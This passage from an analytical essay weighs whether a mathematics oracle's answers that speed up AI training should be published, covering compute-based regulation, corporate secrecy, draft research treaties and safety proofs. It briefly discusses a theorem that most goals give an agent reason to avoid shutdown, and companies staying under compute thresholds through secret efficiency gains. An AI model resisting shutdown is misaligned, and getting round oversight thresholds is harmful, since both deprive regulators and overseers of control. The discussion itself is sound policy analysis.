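| 10 | 17 months |
| 352, the estimate for the change from LSTMs to transformers | 3.6 years |

If the owner withheld a 1.4-fold gain and nobody else ever found it, the frontier would be about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise be. Withholding an advance as large as the transformer would matter far more, if the owner recognized it.

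### Who can use an efficiency gain

Suppose a method makes training ten times as efficient at every scale. A company that can use 10²⁷ FLOP on a run could then train a model that used to take 10²⁸, and a start-up with 10²⁴ FLOP could train one that used to take 10²⁵. The company would still have a thousand times as much compute as the start-up. But more developers could now reach any given level of capability. If a dangerous ability used to take 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, anyone with 10²⁵ could now train a model that has it.

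An improvement that grows with scale would also put the large company further ahead. In the earlier example, where the exponent *β* rises from 0.28 to 0.35, a developer training on 10¹¹ tokens gains a factor of 3.2 in data, while one training on 10¹³ tokens gains a factor of 10.

A small laboratory has the stronger reason to look for such methods, because it can't afford the computing power to get the same result without them. Magic describes algorithmic efficiency as its only option, since it doesn't have 100,000 chips. Its larger run cost about $4 million, and its own scaling laws imply that an equally capable model would have cost more than $100 million without the efficiency gains, or roughly 25 times as much.

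However, Magic had to find out which of its ideas worked on large models, and an oracle's answers would also be untested. If the owner published a list of promising formulas, companies with enough chips to try them all would be best able to use it. Publishing a tested recipe would help small developers more. Muon began in a public contest for training a tiny model, and Moonshot AI then used a variant of it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Once a method has worked at that size, others can adopt it without paying to repeat those tests.

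An answer that stays inside one large company speeds up frontier AI development without helping that company's rivals, at least until an employee takes the answer to another company. Publishing the answer speeds up everyone's work and can't be undone.

### Rules that count only training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is easy to check but is a proxy for capability, so every efficiency gain makes these thresholds less accurate.

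Magic's smaller run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much compute as GPT-3. Its larger run used about ten times as much, 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well under the European limit of 10²⁵. If cost tracks compute, an equally good model made with ordinary methods would have needed at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the limit. Most Claude models released in 2026 may also fall outside SB 53's definition. Anthropic's chief architect wrote that they took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, although the law's count, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could be higher.

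A regulator could respond to a tenfold efficiency gain by lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At Magic's prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.5 million, so the regulator would have to monitor far more organizations. It would also have to know about the gain. A company that keeps a more efficient method secret can train a model well above the intended level of capability while staying under the old threshold.

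Pachocki wants AI companies to use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. A limit on loss would automatically account for any better algorithm, whether it came from an oracle or a person. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But a loss limit ignores reinforcement learning, and developers can only predict a run's final loss, whereas they know its compute budget in advance. A surprisingly good method would make that prediction wrong.

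### What developers keep secret

AI companies treat knowledge about training as valuable even when it contains no algorithm. For its study of research at Anthropic, METR saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had reserved the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

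That explanation fits both a concern for safety and a wish to stay ahead of competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress demand the full version, which would inform the government without necessarily informing competitors.

OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss record on November 22. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. The public benefited quickly. Within two days, Cotra and Denain had used the figures to calculate how sharply progress in pretraining had accelerated. Anthropic released its own record less than two weeks after that.

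The loss record shows how good OpenAI's models are but not how the company made them. It could still help a rival, much as a bare "yes" from a provability oracle could. A laboratory whose own loss has stalled learns from the record that better methods exist and that looking for them is worth the money.

The companies have been far more open with mathematics. OpenAI put the October papers in a public repository and promised to fund workshops where mathematicians could study the results. OpenAI is careful about its training recipes, so it probably would have kept the theorems secret if they had been useful for training. Their publication is some evidence that they aren't, although this applies only to the theorems OpenAI chose to publish. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster Fourier transform, whose running time he gives as *n* × (log *n*)^0.9999999999999.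 On a billion numbers, ignoring constants, the improvement is about three parts in ten trillion. But Aaronson has no doubt that people would find practical uses for some of the ideas once they understood them, and he notes that AI models might do the understanding instead. The time between a theorem and its use could then be short.

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky's fictional Bob works, adopted a stricter policy in November 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Soares worried that clearer thinking about how minds work could help people build powerful AI as well as safe AI. The policy was also meant to let researchers follow an idea without asking at every step whether they could share it.

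Outsiders never learned whether MIRI had anything dangerous to hide. At the end of 2020 the institute reported that the main research behind the policy had made little progress, and it began to look for other approaches. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy prevents harm, but it does illustrate a drawback, since other researchers could not correct the unpublished work or build on it.

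### Restricting research by treaty or law

MIRI now wants governments to impose limits on everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI applications, and a whitelist would specify work that stays legal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that limiting training runs is not enough because better algorithms and hardware gradually make a potentially lethal AI easier to train.

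A related draft treaty, which Soares and Yudkowsky published with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the forbidden research more precisely. Restricted Research under *Article VIII* includes any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also includes training methods for consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would sort this research into two classes. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and prevent Banned Research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

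The article has no exemption for mathematics, but its wording covers pure mathematics only when somebody applies it. Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions doesn't improve a method for creating frontier models. QuIP#, which uses the same arrangement of points to compress a language model, makes AI more efficient to use, so the agency would have to classify it. This is more sensible than banning whole branches of mathematics, because nobody has to predict a theorem's eventual uses. Polar Express is harder to place. Its result about polynomials belongs to approximation theory, but the paper develops it for Muon and tests it on a language model. The agency could also redraw the boundaries later, so a mathematician working near them couldn't be sure that next year's paper would be legal.

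An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, similarly defines an "algorithmic improvement" partly by its effect, such as reducing the computing resources or data an AI system needs. A definition by effect is hard to evade by rewording, but the effect is often unknown until someone runs the experiment.

Enforcement is the weak point of all these drafts. A large training run, which needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, is easier to detect than Jordan's three coefficients, which fit on a scrap of paper. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that verifying compliance is difficult, especially when inspectors have to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the tests that show whether an idea works, since those need chips, but small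 experiments would be easy to hide.

American law offers a partial precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government sued to stop it and then dropped the case as moot. As the notes to *Article VIII* point out, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the right to free speech. The government has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Whether it could suppress an optimization theorem that somebody proved at home is still an open legal question.

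The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress announced in September 2026, defines the systems it would ban by what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. According to a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An efficiency gain therefore wouldn't move a model out of this definition. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

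The definition might also cover a mathematics-only oracle, because it includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. The oracle's restriction limits only which questions people may ask, so if the underlying model is broadly superhuman, removing the restriction would be an easy modification. A model that had learned only mathematics, as in Hubinger's STEM AI, would more likely be legal.

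### Whether safety gains more than capabilities

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Its categories can be used to sort an oracle's answers. A table of coefficients that a programmer can paste into training code would be a data hazard, because the harm comes from the specific details. News that a much better method exists would be an idea hazard, because it could lead to harm even without details. Bostrom also described a competitiveness hazard, in which information strengthens a rival, and much of what AI companies redact probably belongs in that category.

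A hazardous answer may still be worth publishing, because it may also make AI safer. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. Suppose that a dangerous system is two years away, and the method that would make it safe is three years away. A theorem that brings the system forward by three months and the safety method by twelve shortens the unprotected period from twelve months to three. If it brought both forward by six months, the unprotected period would still be twelve months, but governments would have six months less to prepare.

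The best argument for releasing the answers is that safety work needs proofs more than capabilities work does. A developer can test an optimizer by training a model with it, and Muon was useful long before anybody had a good theory of it. Experiments can't show how a model will behave in every situation it might meet, including ones that its developers can't safely create, but a theorem can cover situations that nobody has tested.

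Software security is one example. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Few organizations can devote that much labor to a proof. Yet AI made it feasible to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. An oracle that wrote proofs on request could make verified software common, including the software that stops thieves from copying a model's weights or keeps an AI agent inside its test environment.

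A verified operating system would add little to training AI models, even though tasks with an automatic checker are ideal for reinforcement learning. Developers already have proof checkers and more unproved statements than they can use.

A more serious objection is that a proof guarantees only what its specification states. Engineers can state precisely that one program must never read another's memory, but nobody can yet write a formula for "this model isn't deceiving its users". Even simple properties of neural networks are hard to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, and proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general. A frontier model has billions of times as many operations.

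Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, may offer a way around this. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Such a model's accuracy can be proved by running every possible input, but a language model has far too many inputs for that. The team tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to depend on a better understanding of how the model works. Mathematics that shortened such proofs further would help safety directly. They also found that small unexplained errors add up and ruin the guarantee. Nobody has shown that the approach can work on models of useful size.

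Theories of how agents behave are probably the safest answers to publish. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on gives a choice of three. If goals value the four outcomes at random, three quarters of them favour staying on, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The theorem doesn't show that real trained models pursue random goals, but it makes a concern about AI precise without helping engineers lower a model's loss.

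Some safety theory also helps AI development. Research on how very wide networks learn features also produced μP, which saves compute. A better theory of learning would probably both explain some dangerous behaviour and save compute. AI companies could use the savings within weeks, while safety researchers might need years to turn the explanation into a method. Bob's complaint on Arbital that safety researchers rarely know which theorem they want points to the same imbalance.

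The owner therefore has a good reason to decide separately whether to publish each answer, for example publishing a proof about an operating system but withholding a better optimizer. Withholding the optimizer would delay frontier AI development by only a couple of months, so withholding makes most sense when the gain is very large or the answer has no use in safety. Answers that would help both safety and AI development could go first to safety researchers at several companies, though any of them might pass the method on to colleagues who train models.

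As another compromise, the owner could use cryptography to show that the oracle had proved a theorem, while keeping the method inside the proof secret. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard assumptions, anyone who has a solution to an NP problem can convince others of this without revealing anything else about the solution. Finding a proof of at most *n* symbols for a given statement is such a problem. Everyone would still learn that the theorem was true, which might be the most useful part for a developer deciding where to search.
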